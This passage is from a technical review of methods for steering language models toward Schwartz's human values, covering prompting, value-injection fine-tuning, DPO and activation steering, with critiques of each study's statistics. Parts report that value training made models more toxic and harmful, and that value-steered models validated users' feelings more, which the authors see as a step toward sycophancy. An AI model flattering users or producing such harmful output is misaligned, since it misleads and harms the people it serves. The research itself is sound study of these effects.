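The age of the models does not explain this result. Moore and colleagues tested GPT-4o, the same model that *Value Portrait* steered with some success, and value anchoring worked on an older version of GPT-4. Using bare value names does not fully explain it either, because a study of open dialogue, described below, found that they had clear effects on a much smaller model.

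Hyland and colleagues found that answers were consistent for sixteen of the nineteen values when they put all the items in one prompt, but not reliably consistent for any value when they put each item in a separate prompt. This follows from the design of their test. They used the same persona prompt every time, so the answers varied only at random, and random variation in one separate prompt can't be related to random variation in another. The finding therefore doesn't show whether a value word can change the answer to a single item.

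A more likely explanation is the way Moore and colleagues measured influence:

influence of a word = *p*(*c* with the word) − *p*(*c* without it),

where *p* is the probability the model gives to an answer and *c* is the answer it favors once the word is in the prompt. The measure doesn't take into account whether *c* is "like me" or "not like me".

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering "like me" to an item about creativity. Adding "self-direction" raises this to 98%, an influence of 0.08. Adding "conformity" lowers it to 30%, so "not like me" becomes the favored answer and its probability rises from 10% to 70%, an influence of 0.60. Both words have the effect that the circle predicts, but "self-direction" ranks lower because the probability of "like me" was already high.

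The *Value Portrait* results depend on whether falls count as well as rises. Six of the ten values rose most in response to their own prompt, but only three changed most in response to it when falls count as much as rises. Universalism, for instance, changed more when the prompt named power than when it named universalism.

This probably explains only part of the negative result. Opposing words could outrank the matching one, but words from elsewhere on the circle should have had little influence. The two-answer format may also have hidden modest shifts that a six-point scale would reveal, although Moore and colleagues used the probabilities of the answers where they could. To find out how much of the failure comes from the measure, researchers could repeat the test with definitions and record whether each word made "like me" more or less likely. Moore and colleagues caution that models may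 encode values in a way their test did not detect.

### Steering replies in open dialogue

Giving ratings differs from ordinary use, in which a model writes its own text. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* describes a method for scoring how well a prompt steers written replies. The method requires a set of conversations and a classifier, a program that decides whether a text expresses a given value.

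The researchers used 1,000 short everyday dialogues. For each dialogue and value, the classifier first checked whether the last two turns expressed the value. The model then wrote the next turn, and the classifier checked the last turn together with the reply. This gives four counts for each value:

- *G*, gained: the value was absent before and present afterward
- *R*, retained: present both times
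- *L*, lost: present before and absent afterward
- *N*, neutral: absent both times

The raw score is

*S* = *G* + *R* − *L* − 0.5*N*.

Losing a value costs more than failing to add one, because some values don't fit every conversation. The lowest possible score, *S*min, depends on how many dialogues expressed the value at the start, so the researchers rescale the result to run from 0 to 1:

final score = (*S* − *S*min) / (1,000 − *S*min).

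With the value prompt, 550 dialogues gained self-direction, 292 retained it, 18 lost it and 140 stayed neutral, so *S* = 550 + 292 − 18 − 70 = 754. At the start, 310 dialogues expressed self-direction and 690 did not, so *S*min = −310 − 345 = −655. The final score is 1,409 / 1,655, or 0.85.

With the baseline prompt, the researchers requested only a short response; with the value prompt, they also requested that it align with a named value. They chose Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, a small open model, because its makers had removed moral guardrails from its training that could have interfered with the test. The last column of the table gives the classifier's accuracy as an F1 score, which accounts for both wrong and missed labels and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

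| Value | Baseline prompt | Value prompt | Change | Classifier F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.39 | 0.85 | +0.46 | 0.50 |
| Stimulation | 0.69 | 0.83 | +0.14 | 0.63 |
| Hedonism | 0.50 | 0.86 | +0.36 | 0.71 |
| Achievement | 0.57 | 0.93 | +0.37 | 0.64 |
| Power | 0.64 | 0.87 | +0.22 | 0.54 |
| Security | 0.55 | 0.88 | +0.33 | 0.51 |
| Conformity | 0.44 | 0.54 | +0.10 | 0.81 |
| Tradition | 0.54 | 0.83 | +0.29 | 0.73 |
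| Benevolence | 0.61 | 0.80 | +0.19 | 0.70 |
| Universalism | 0.81 | 0.93 | +0.12 | 0.58 |

The average rose from 0.57 to 0.83. The choice of weights matters little here, because the unweighted share of texts that expressed the named value after the reply rose by a similar amount, from 55% to 82%.

The paper lists universalism among the values that benefited most, but its figures show that universalism had one of the smallest gains. Universalism already scored 0.81 with the baseline prompt, so it had little room to rise. Conformity started much lower and still barely changed. The researchers suggest that conformity is too abstract or depends too much on the social setting to be expressed in a short reply.

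The classifier is the weakest part of the procedure. Its overall F1 score was only 0.66, and it did worst on self-direction, the value with the largest gain. Its errors affect both prompts, so they can't easily explain an improvement in all ten values. But a prompt that names a value may lead the model to use that word or its synonyms, and the classifier might count such a reply as expressing the value even if the advice hadn't changed. Human readers could check this, but the study did not use any.

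The procedure can help developers choose between prompts, and they could extend it to prompts that fit a user's whole value profile. But the researchers scored only the value that each prompt named, so the results don't show whether a reply that expressed more power also expressed more achievement or less universalism.

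## Training models on value priorities

To train a model on a value profile, researchers have to turn a list of survey scores into examples the model can learn from. In one study, training brought models closer to a target profile than instructions did, but in others it did worse than an instruction or changed behavior that had no obvious link to the target.

### From survey scores to a training signal

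Researchers can use a value profile to train a model in two ways. They can collect texts labeled with the values each text expresses and train the model to write the ones that fit the profile. Or they can train the model to answer questions about values in line with the profile's scores.

Kang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Values to Opinions*, combined the two in a method called value injection. Large surveys are expensive, so they wanted models that could stand in for people with known values and predict their opinions and behavior. The value-injected models predicted both better than the alternatives they tried.

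Suppose the target is an invented person who rates security 6 out of 6 and stimulation 1. Value injection then works as follows:

1. **Argument generation.** The model practices writing arguments that fit the profile, such as a case for stricter building rules because they keep people safe.
2. **Question answering.** The model practices stating how far it agrees with statements about values. For this person, the correct answer is strong agreement with a statement about safety and strong disagreement with one about thrills.

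Fine-tuning of this kind normally minimizes

loss = −Σ log *p*(next word | the words before it),

where the sum runs over the words of each correct answer. If the model gives the correct rating a probability of 0.1, that rating adds 2.3 to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.5 reduces this to 0.7. Each update changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Another early project, *Value FULCRA* (2024) by Yao and colleagues, produced a dataset that links models' outputs to Schwartz's ten values. Developers can use scores on these values as a different training signal, rewarding a model for answers that score close to a target profile.

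### Training on 154 profiles

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, used value injection to train 154 versions of Llama-2 7B, a small open model from 2023, each on one value profile. Fourteen profiles were artificial extremes that rated one value, or one higher-order group of values, 6 and everything else 1. The other 140 came from real respondents to the European Social Survey, the ten whose priorities were closest to each extreme.

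The researchers gave each model the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire and compared its scores with the target profile. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared error was 0.076 for trained models and 0.108 for models given the profile in a prompt. If 0 to 1 covers the whole six-point rating scale, the typical errors are about 1.4 and 1.6 points, so neither method was precise. Training also had an advantage in this comparison, because the second stage of value injection trains models to answer this kind of questionnaire.

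Choi and colleagues then tested the models' safety. In one test, the models completed each of 3,000 provocative sentence openings ten times, and a program counted the openings that led to at least one toxic completion. In another, the models completed sentences about people from various social groups, and a program counted the negative completions. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same model on data unrelated to values.

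| Version of Llama-2 7B | Openings with a toxic completion | Negative sentences about groups |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 5.9% | 15.5% |
| Grammar correction | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| Dialogue summaries | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| Value profile in the prompt | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| Trained on a value profile (average) | 30.9% | 18.5% |

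Training models on value profiles nearly doubled toxicity, while putting the same profiles in a prompt hardly changed it. This suggests that the training caused the increase, although Choi and colleagues attribute the harms to the values themselves.

The training arguments were not toxic. Only five of the more than 8,000 scored above 50% on a toxicity measure. The problem may be their form, because they give reasons for a conclusion. A model trained on them may learn to justify whatever it reads, including a prejudiced question. Five of the eight answers that the researchers print to illustrate links between values and harms begin with "Because", including a reply to a racist question. Training on the same arguments without a target profile would test this explanation, but the study has no such control.

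The results for negative sentences are less clear, since every kind of training increased them. In a later test with the larger Gemma 3 27B, a profile in the prompt increased them from 16.8% to 23.8%, while training increased them to 18.0%.

### Which values went with which harms

Choi and colleagues looked for links between values and particular harms by giving the 154 models harmful requests from two collections, one with 11 categories and the other with 14. GPT-4o judged the answers. They then used a regression to estimate how the rate of harmful answers in each category changed with the importance of each value in the models' profiles. The table lists the harms that they link to more than one value.

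| Harm | More common with | Less common with |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Hedonism, self-direction | Achievement |
| Hate speech | Power | Achievement |
| Discrimination | Power, stimulation | – |
| Unethical political campaigning | Hedonism, conformity, universalism | – |
| Deception | Universalism | Power |
| Physical harm and violence | Hedonism | Power |

Most of these harms don't fit Schwartz's theory, which predicts that a behavior's links to the values decline steadily around the circle. Hedonism, conformity and universalism were all linked to more political campaigning, yet they are about as far apart as three values on the circle can be. Power and achievement are neighbors but had opposite links to hate speech. Deception fits the circle best, because power and universalism are opposites and their links to deception had opposite signs.

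On this evidence, the harms are linked mainly to single values, but the analysis could have missed a circular pattern. If the regression included all ten values at once, it estimated the effect of each with the others held constant, which removes whatever neighboring values have in common. Some of the links may also be accidental. The researchers discuss about 20 links, but ten values and 25 categories make 250 possible links, and chance alone would produce about 12 at the usual 5% threshold.

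Their explanation draws on studies of people, in which hedonism is associated with delinquency and rejection of legal norms, and security with less white-collar crime. A model trained to value achievement might avoid conduct that would damage a reputation.

The psychological explanation works less well for power. Choi and colleagues cite a study in which people who valued power were more accepting of violence, but the models trained toward power gave fewer harmful answers about it. The researchers suggest this is because the training arguments labeled with power often favor preventing violence. They also attribute the link between stimulation and fewer illegal suggestions to the training data, which includes a debate about police entrapment, and they call the link between universalism and deception hard to explain. Researchers could explain almost any result by appealing to psychology when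 the models match human studies and to the training data when they don't. To separate the two causes, they could train models on a second set of arguments and see which links remain.

### Telling a model to disregard a value

The proposed remedy is to add one sentence to the prompt telling the model that it may hold a certain value but should disregard it in this context. Choi and colleagues tried this on the three harms with the strongest positive links to a value. They used the 11 models trained most strongly toward that value and rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

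| Harm (value to disregard) | Original model | Trained models | Trained, general safety prompt | Trained, disregard the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content (self-direction) | 4.31 | 4.10 | 2.87 | 2.45 |
| Deception (universalism) | 3.51 | 3.43 | 2.91 | 2.69 |
| Political campaigning (universalism) | 3.94 | 3.50 | 2.87 | 2.65 |

The sentence reduced harm in the trained models more than a general request to be safe did. In three newer models without value training, the general request worked better in seven of nine comparisons. Choi and colleagues didn't test a sentence about an unrelated value, so any hint that caution is needed may be enough to produce the improvement.

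The table also shows that value training does not always make models more harmful. These models were expected to be the most harmful because of their values, but they scored slightly lower than the original model on all three harms.

### A "tax" on the other values

The circle mainly predicts how steering one value affects the others, and harm categories measure those effects only indirectly. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) tracked all ten values before and after steering.

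They had GPT-4o-mini write 264 everyday scenes, covering 12 countries and 11 topics such as work and religion. For each scene and each of 56 narrower values, it also wrote one action that expresses the value and one that suppresses it, for a total of 29,568 actions. In a scene where a father is making breakfast for his children, pouring plenty of syrup on the pancakes expresses hedonism, and going without his own coffee suppresses it.

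The model being tested rates every action on a five-point scale, which the researchers convert to a range from −1 to 1. They reverse the sign for actions that suppress a value, then average the ratings for each value, which gives ten scores per scene. The ten values are therefore scored in the same context, but the model never has to choose between them and could endorse every one.

For each scene, the shift in a value is its score after steering minus its score before. Chen and Shen correlate the shifts of every pair of values across scenes. If steering raises conformity in the same scenes where it raises security, the two are coupled. The tax on the whole system is

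tax = √(sum of all squared correlations) / √10.

This tax differs from an ordinary side effect in two ways. It uses squared correlations, which have no sign, so values that rise together add to it just as values that trade off do. It also leaves out any side effect that is the same size in every scene, such as a uniform drop in universalism when steering toward power, because a constant shift has no correlation with anything. Chen and Shen also define the average shift in each value per unit of gain in the target, which is closer to the circle's prediction, but their main results use the correlations.

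The researchers steered four models by putting example decisions in the prompt. They also trained one of the four, Qwen3-4B, using direct preference optimization (DPO) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate good answers. The table shows how far Qwen moved in the intended direction. The training figures are averages over checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different stages of training.

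| Goal | Prompt with eight examples | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise security | 0.16 | −0.12 | −0.15 |
| Lower power | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Lower hedonism | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Lower stimulation | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Training did worse than prompting on three of the four goals, and both kinds of training lowered security when they should have raised it. Early checkpoints lower the averages somewhat, but they can't easily explain a shift in the wrong direction.

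The tax is hard to distinguish from chance. With about 80 scenes in the test set, two unrelated shifts typically have a correlation of about 0.11, positive or negative. The figures for individual values suggest that the researchers left out each value's correlation with itself and divided by 10 rather than √10. If so, ten unrelated values would have a tax of about 0.11. The reported taxes for the main prompting experiments run from 0.09 to 0.15, whether the target moved by 0.83 in the intended direction or by 0.18 in the wrong one. The researchers checked their results with resampled scenes and another measure of correlation, but not with shuffled scenes, which would show how much tax arises by chance.

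Chen and Shen conclude that the tax recovers Schwartz's circle because the values that often had the highest taxes, conformity, tradition and security, are next to each other on it. But three values picked at random from the ten would be consecutive one time in twelve. A high tax also shows only that a value is coupled to other values, not which ones or in which direction. The strongest couplings often linked distant values. Negative couplings between opposites would support the circle, but Chen and Shen report no measure of fit across the 45 pairs of values.

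One of Chen and Shen's examples doesn't fit Schwartz's circle, in which lower power should go with more benevolence. Before steering, a volunteer at a crowded health fair guides families to services and offers to watch their children. After the model is steered against power, the volunteer waits quietly and lets the families manage alone. Steering reduced helping as well as taking charge. Chen and Shen chose the example for its large change, so it doesn't show how common this is.

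### Side effects of benign values

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained models on 15 everyday values, including honesty, creativity and empathy. They chose not to use Schwartz's values, arguing that his questionnaires rely on respondents having coherent preferences and that values such as universalism are hard to express in a conversation.

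Their data came from four existing collections of paired answers. A language model listed the values in each answer, and the researchers kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed the target value. That answer became the preferred one, even if the original raters had rejected it. They then applied DPO, which minimizes

loss = −log σ(*β* × (log *r*₁ − log *r*₂)).

Here *r*₁ is how many times more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, *r*₂ is the same ratio for the other answer, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). The loss starts at 0.69. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the other half as likely, the loss falls to 0.25 with *β* = 0.9 but only to 0.63 with *β* = 0.1. A smaller *β* therefore lets the model move further from its starting point before the loss levels off. When training was combined with an instruction, creativity appeared in 22% of answers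 at *β* = 0.1 and in 51% at *β* = 0.01.

The researchers tested eight models on 6,360 requests to write about political topics. The table averages how often the target value appeared.

| Models | No steering | Instruction | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (3 models) | 2% | 2% | 8% | 24% |
| After the first stage of instruction training (2) | 3% | 30% | 4% | 35% |
| Fully instruction-tuned (3) | 3% | 38% | 4% | 42% |

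The instruction had no effect on base models, so training was necessary. In instruction-tuned models, which most people use, training alone had almost no effect, and an instruction produced nearly all of the change.

Training toward one value also brought out related ones, such as innovation with creativity and fairness with justice. These pairs are close to synonyms, so they provide little evidence about whether values form a circle. Empathy and understanding were among the five most common values for most training targets, even violence, which suggests that the models express them by default.

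Other side effects were less predictable. The researchers measured 14 kinds of humanlike behavior and found that models steered toward any of the target values showed more empathy toward users and validated their feelings and opinions more. They see this as a step toward sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. On 500 harmful requests, models steered toward honesty, empathy or privacy refused more often than before. Models steered toward creativity refused less often than those steered toward deception or violence, but this comparison is uneven because deception and violence had little training data and appeared in fewer than 10% of answers.

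All these tests combined training with an instruction. Since training alone had so little effect in the instruction-tuned models, the instruction may have caused much of the change. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed.

### Deciding when to train

Zhang and colleagues tried to predict which values need training and which an instruction can change. Their scores come from 242 questions in the World Values Survey, which wasn't designed to measure Schwartz's values. Five language models judged which of the ten values each question concerns and whether agreement counts for or against it. A model's score for a value is

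score = Σ *w* × (average answer, weighted by the probability of each answer),

where the sum runs over the questions and *w* is +1, −1 or 0.

This scoring method makes a large international survey usable, but the human results raise doubts about it. Power ranks second among the ten values worldwide, whereas it consistently ranks near the bottom in Schwartz's own questionnaires. The models may have linked power to questions about something else, or the scores for different values may not be on comparable scales. Either way, a model trained toward this average would learn priorities that most people don't report. The scores for power also move in steps of about one sixth, which suggests that only a couple of questions measure it.

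The researchers measured how far four methods shifted each value in two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. The methods were an instruction, a request to reason step by step, SFT and DPO. SFT produced a larger shift than an instruction in 15 of 20 cases. In the Llama model, for example, SFT shifted power by 0.84 and an instruction shifted it by 0.17. Training worked much better here than in Chen and Shen's experiment, perhaps because the training data and the measures differed.

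For each value, Zhang and colleagues then prescribed the least resource-intensive method that shifted it by more than a threshold based on differences between countries. On a second dataset, 14 of the 20 prescriptions were correct, but always prescribing an instruction would have been correct in 17 cases. Only one of the five prescriptions for training was correct. For example, they had prescribed training for Qwen's power value, but an instruction alone raised its score from 0.44 to 0.85.

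### Persistence and a fixed profile

The main advantage of training is persistence, and it may also preserve more variety. Arora and colleagues found that an instruction reduced the number of different values in a model's answers, while training alone kept it about the same or raised it. But persistence only helps if the training has an effect, and it had little effect on their instruction-tuned models.

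A drawback of training is that it fixes the model's value profile, even if a different person uses the model or its user's priorities change. Choi and colleagues needed about four hours on one graphics processor to train each profile, or roughly 600 hours for all 154. Training one small adapter per value and combining the adapters avoids a new run for every profile. Further training can also disturb how the values relate to one another, since *Steering Geometry* found that value directions fit the circle less well after instruction tuning.

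## Steering by adding value directions to activations

Activation steering, unlike training, leaves a model's value profile adjustable. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept such as security roughly as one direction in its activation space. If the hypothesis is correct, moving the activations along that direction should make the model's text express security more strongly.

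### From examples to a direction

For each token (a word or part of a word), a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Researchers record this list at one layer while the model processes answers that express the target value and answers that don't. With *N* contrastive pairs, the value direction is

*v* = (1/*N*) Σ (*a*⁺ − *a*⁻),

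where *a*⁺ is the activation for the answer that expresses the value and *a*⁻ is the activation for the other answer. As the model writes, a program replaces each activation *h* at that layer with

*h* + *α* × *v*.

The number *α* sets the steering strength, and a negative *α* steers away from the value. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses the same two formulas for behaviors of any kind.

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers, and two pairs of answers about security gave these results:

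| Pair | Answer that expresses security | Other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (5, 1) | (3, 2) | (2, −1) |

The average difference is (2, 0). The first number is higher for the security answer in both pairs. The second number rises in one pair and falls in the other, so its changes cancel out. It might reflect the topic. With *α* = 1.5, an activation of (1, 4) becomes (4, 4), and with *α* = −1.5 it becomes (−2, 4).

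This canceling is why researchers use many pairs. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) distinguishes activation addition, which uses a single pair, from contrastive activation addition, which averages over many. For the second method, researchers often make each pair from two copies of a multiple-choice question, each followed by a different answer, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) does.

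Researchers without matched pairs can label a large set of responses instead. They average the activations for the responses that express the value and subtract the average for the rest. This lets them use ordinary conversations, but the responses in the two sets may answer different questions. If most of the responses that express security are about insurance, the direction will partly represent insurance.

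### Choosing the layer and the strength

*VISPA* (2026) describes value steering as three choices: how to estimate the direction, how strongly to add it, and at which layers.

Researchers usually choose layers near the middle of the model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, adds its vector halfway through so that the remaining layers can act on the change. The surest way to find the best layer is to steer at each one and measure the model's behavior, but this takes many runs. *Sweep Less, Steer More* proposes estimating the best layer from how cleanly the two sets of training activations separate along the direction at each layer. Researchers already have those activations, so they don't need to run the model again.

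The same *α* can have very different effects in different layers and models because the typical length of residual stream activations varies between them. An added vector of length 10 is half as long as an activation of length 20, but only a twentieth as long as one of length 200. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore also measures steering strength relative to the typical activation length.

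Adding a value direction too strongly damages the model's general ability. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han and colleagues chose the layer and strength in two steps. They first averaged the model's scores on Schwartz's questionnaire over ten strengths at each layer and picked the layer with the highest average. They then chose the greatest strength that lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, by less than 5 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the chosen strength was *α* = 4, and the best layer for nearly every value was between 12 and 15 of 28.

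The procedure worked less well in other models. In the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the chosen layers ranged from the first to the last, and no later layer can act on a change made in the last one. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised scores on the Chinese questionnaire by an average of 1.36 points when *α* was 2 but lowered them by 1.71 when *α* was 4. Scores for the model's written answers in Chinese still rose slightly, so the larger *α* may have disrupted how it gave ratings.

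### ConVA: matched examples and the smallest sufficient push

*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConVA, a method designed to avoid using biased examples and pushing activations more strongly than necessary.

The researchers first asked GPT-4o for sentences that support security and sentences that oppose it. The supporting sentences were often about digital and financial matters, while the opposing ones were often about individuals and social policies. Only 3 of the 25 most frequent words in each set appeared in both. A direction built from these sentences could represent computer security instead of security as Schwartz defines it.

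For ConVA, GPT-4o wrote 100 texts supporting each value and then rewrote each one so that the character acts on the opposite value in the same situation. In one pair, a school principal introduces an anti-bullying program in the first text and decides against it in the second because she believes students should learn to handle conflicts themselves. With this method, 17 of the 25 most frequent words appeared in both sets.

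ConVA finds its directions with a classifier instead of by subtracting averages. The classifier estimates the probability that an activation *h* comes from a text that expresses the value:

*P*(*h*) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss and turns any number into one between 0 and 1, *w* is a list of learned weights and *b* is a learned constant. The value direction is *w* scaled to length one. ConVA then applies the smallest push that raises the probability to a chosen threshold *P*₀:

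push = (ln(*P*₀ / (1 − *P*₀)) − *w* · *h* − *b*) / |*w*|.

If the probability is already high enough, the push is zero. It is also zero if a separate program, the gate, judges that the user's request has nothing to do with the value. Suppose the gate is open, *w* has length 2 and *P*₀ is 0.92, which makes the logarithm 2.44:

| *w* · *h* + *b* | Probability before the push | Push |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.72 |
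| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0 |

ConVA repeats this calculation for every token at each layer where the classifier is more than 90% accurate. It skips the last five layers, where steering made the text less fluent. Researchers still have to choose *P*₀, which ranged from 0.88 for conformity to 0.975 for security in Llama-2-7B.

### How well ConVA works

Jin and colleagues tested each value with 100 questions that set it against something else, such as whether to spend a bonus on a luxurious vacation or save it for a child's education. GPT-4o judged whether each answer put the target value first. On Llama-2-7B, ConVA's relative improvement averaged 29.6% across the ten values. On eight other models, the reported gains ranged from about 14% to 99%.

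Three people also judged a sample of the Llama-2 answers, with ten questions for each value. The ranges show the lowest and highest results among the three judges.

| Method | Answers that put the value first | Fluent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 30–43% | 99–100% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 47–52% | 85–86% |
| ConVA | 79–87% | 99–100% |

Success was uneven across the values. It was lower for power, both with ConVA and with the methods it was compared to.

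The low success rate for instructions probably has a lot to do with how Llama-2 usually answers. Without steering, its answers often describe such a choice as a personal decision and list pros and cons, which the test counts as a failure. ConVA may overcome this tendency because all its training texts take a side. A newer model that answers more directly might do much better with an instruction.

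ConVA worked about as well when the prompt told the model to play someone who violates the target value. A developer could use this to keep a model's values stable, but the vector can also override what a user asks for.

Steering without the gate greatly reduced the model's general ability. On four MMLU subjects, the original model answered 47.6% of the questions correctly. It answered 27.2% correctly with ungated steering, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and 45.5% with the gate. The gate helps mostly by turning steering off for unrelated questions, so it doesn't make steering itself less harmful. For example, a question about how to invest savings safely involves both security and facts, and the model could still get the facts wrong when the gate opens.

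One hundred pairs may also be close to the minimum for some values. When Jin and colleagues used only 80% of the pairs on Qwen2.5-14B, success fell by about 13% to 40% for achievement and power but did not fall for hedonism or stimulation.

ConVA's adjustable push and its use of many layers are more likely explanations for its success than its classifier. When Han and colleagues built directions from the same activations using both methods, subtracting averages raised questionnaire scores by 2.41 points in Qwen2.5-7B, while training a classifier raised them by 1.72. A classifier favors whatever separates the two sets of activations most cleanly, even if they differ more in some other respect. *Steering Geometry* compares other ways of extracting directions.

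### Directions with and without an instruction

A model might express a value through the same internal process whether or not it is instructed to, or it might use two different processes. To find out, Han and colleagues collected 26,334 opening messages related to Schwartz's values from real conversations with chatbots. Models answered these messages both without any instruction about values and with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that told them to prioritize one of the ten values.

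GPT-4o-mini labeled whether each response expressed the value, and agreed with human annotators on 91.5% of a sample. Within each condition, the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens of each response, then subtracted the average for responses that did not express the value from the average for those that did. This gave every value an *intrinsic* direction, from responses without an instruction, and a *prompted* direction, from responses with one.

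The intrinsic and prompted directions for a value partly overlap. Han and colleagues represent the overlap with a shared axis, the line that best captures both directions, and the difference with a second axis at right angles to it. If the intrinsic direction were (4, 2) and the prompted one (4, −2), the shared axis would be (1, 0). The part unique to the intrinsic direction would point along (0, 1), and the part unique to the prompted direction along (0, −1).

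For their steering tests, they separated the directions differently, by removing from each one whatever lies along the other:

remainder = *v*₁ − ((*v*₁ · *v*₂) / (*v*₂ · *v*₂)) × *v*₂.

In the example, the intrinsic remainder is (4, 2) − 0.6 × (4, −2) = (1.6, 3.2). It is at right angles to the prompted direction, but it still has a component of 1.6 along the shared axis. So if a remainder steers a model, the effect does not necessarily come from the unique part.

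### Results on questionnaires and dilemmas

The table shows how much each direction raised the score for its own value in Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the ten values. All the directions came from English text.

| Direction added | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.86 | +1.37 | +2.13 | +2.05 | +1.29 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.49 | +2.71 | +2.46 | +1.95 |
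| Intrinsic remainder | +0.23 | +0.56 | +0.87 | +1.28 | −0.58 |
| Prompted remainder | +1.31 | +0.99 | +1.96 | +1.89 | +1.96 |

The English gains are large on a scale from 1 to 6, but they are somewhat inflated because the researchers also used the questionnaire to choose the layer and the strength. The gains in other languages are more convincing and suggest that the directions represent more than English vocabulary, at least in a model of this size. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, at half the strength, intrinsic directions raised English scores by 0.80 but lowered scores in all four other languages. In four additional models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, average gains over the five languages ranged from 0.66 to 1.81.

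Steering had less effect on written answers. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote answers to the English questions and GPT-4o rated them from 0 to 10, the intrinsic directions added 1.03 points and the prompted directions added 1.12. These gains are about a tenth of the scale, compared with more than a third for the questionnaire ratings. The advantage of the prompted directions also nearly disappeared. Some of their advantage on the questionnaire may come from their length, because *α* multiplies each vector without normalizing it, so longer vectors change the activations more.

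Han and colleagues also had GPT-4o write 3,000 dilemmas in which values conflict, and kept 2,973 after checking them by hand. In one, a team leader must decide whether to ask a colleague with problems at home to work overtime before a deadline. GPT-4o-mini compared the model's answers with and without steering and chose the one that expressed the target value more strongly, or judged them tied. Both kinds of direction made the model express the target value more, and the prompted ones were slightly more effective. The effects were moderately smaller in other languages.

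GPT-4o-mini judged the steered answers and had also labeled the responses used to build the directions, so any quirk in how it understands a value would favor the steered answers. Three other judges found the same general trends, though the judges agreed only moderately on individual answers.

A test with text-based games relies less on judging which value a text expresses. Steering toward power increased a measure of power-seeking by 11.3% with the prompted direction and 6.6% with the intrinsic one. Steering toward benevolence reduced the measure by about 3% with either direction.

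Values that already scored high rose less, with correlations of −0.66 and −0.74 between the original score and the gain. Han and colleagues take this as evidence of a ceiling, which is plausible, but these correlations don't establish it. A gain is the new score minus the original one, and that subtraction alone produces a negative correlation. If the new scores were unrelated to the original ones and varied just as much, the correlation would be −0.71.

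### What differs between the two directions

Steering with the prompted directions tends to produce words that name the value. For achievement, frequent words included "achievement", "growth" and "goals" with the prompted direction, and "work", "project" and "high" with the intrinsic one. Han and colleagues conclude that the part unique to the intrinsic directions makes the wording more diverse. The difference in diversity is clear when only the unique parts are compared, but it almost vanishes for the full directions on a measure that adjusts for answer length.

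The way they built the directions may explain some of the contrast. Without an instruction, whether a response expresses achievement depends heavily on the question. In one of their examples, the response that expresses achievement answers a question about getting a higher salary, while the contrasting response answers someone who wants to stop judging themselves by their productivity. The intrinsic direction may therefore include topics that tend to come with a value, a problem that ConVA's matched pairs are meant to reduce.

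The prompted part also makes models more likely to follow some instructions unrelated to values, perhaps again because of how it is constructed. When an instruction asks the model to express a value, only responses that express it follow the instruction. The difference between responses that express the value and those that don't therefore mixes the value with obedience.

### Whether the directions form a circle

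Han and colleagues then looked for Schwartz's circle in the shared axes of the ten values. In Qwen2.5-7B, two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variation among these axes. Two dimensions would capture about 22% for ten unrelated directions in such a large space, and 100% for a perfect circle. The shared axes therefore lie fairly close to a plane.

It is less certain that they lie there in Schwartz's order. The fit to his four higher-order groups was about 0.6 to 0.7 (R², where 1 is perfect), but random directions score above 0.5. With all ten values, only Qwen2.5-7B did clearly better than random.

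ConVA's directions provide a rough second check. Jin and colleagues published the cosines between all ten directions in a middle layer of Llama-2-7B, which give these averages by distance around the circle:

| Steps apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The similarity between value directions falls with distance around the circle, as the theory predicts, but the decline is small compared with the differences between individual pairs. Self-direction and security are opposites on the circle but have a cosine of 0.51, while power and security are neighbors with a cosine of only 0.23. The cosines are generally positive, as expected for directions that are not centered. Similar directions may still affect a model's answers differently, and *Steering Geometry* measures those effects separately.

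Han and colleagues found no circle in the unique parts when they mapped the ten difference axes, and two dimensions also captured notably less of the variation. This is likely because the difference between the prompted and intrinsic directions is similar for every value, with an average cosine of 0.48 between values. The difference seems to reflect whether there is an instruction more than which value the instruction names.

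This supports their view that the relations between values are in the part that both conditions share. The prompted remainders still seem to contain something about particular values, since they raised the matching scores and strongly favored words for the value, including words in other languages. Some of their effect on the scores may come from the shared axis, but the vocabulary suggests that they also help the model name the value it was asked for.

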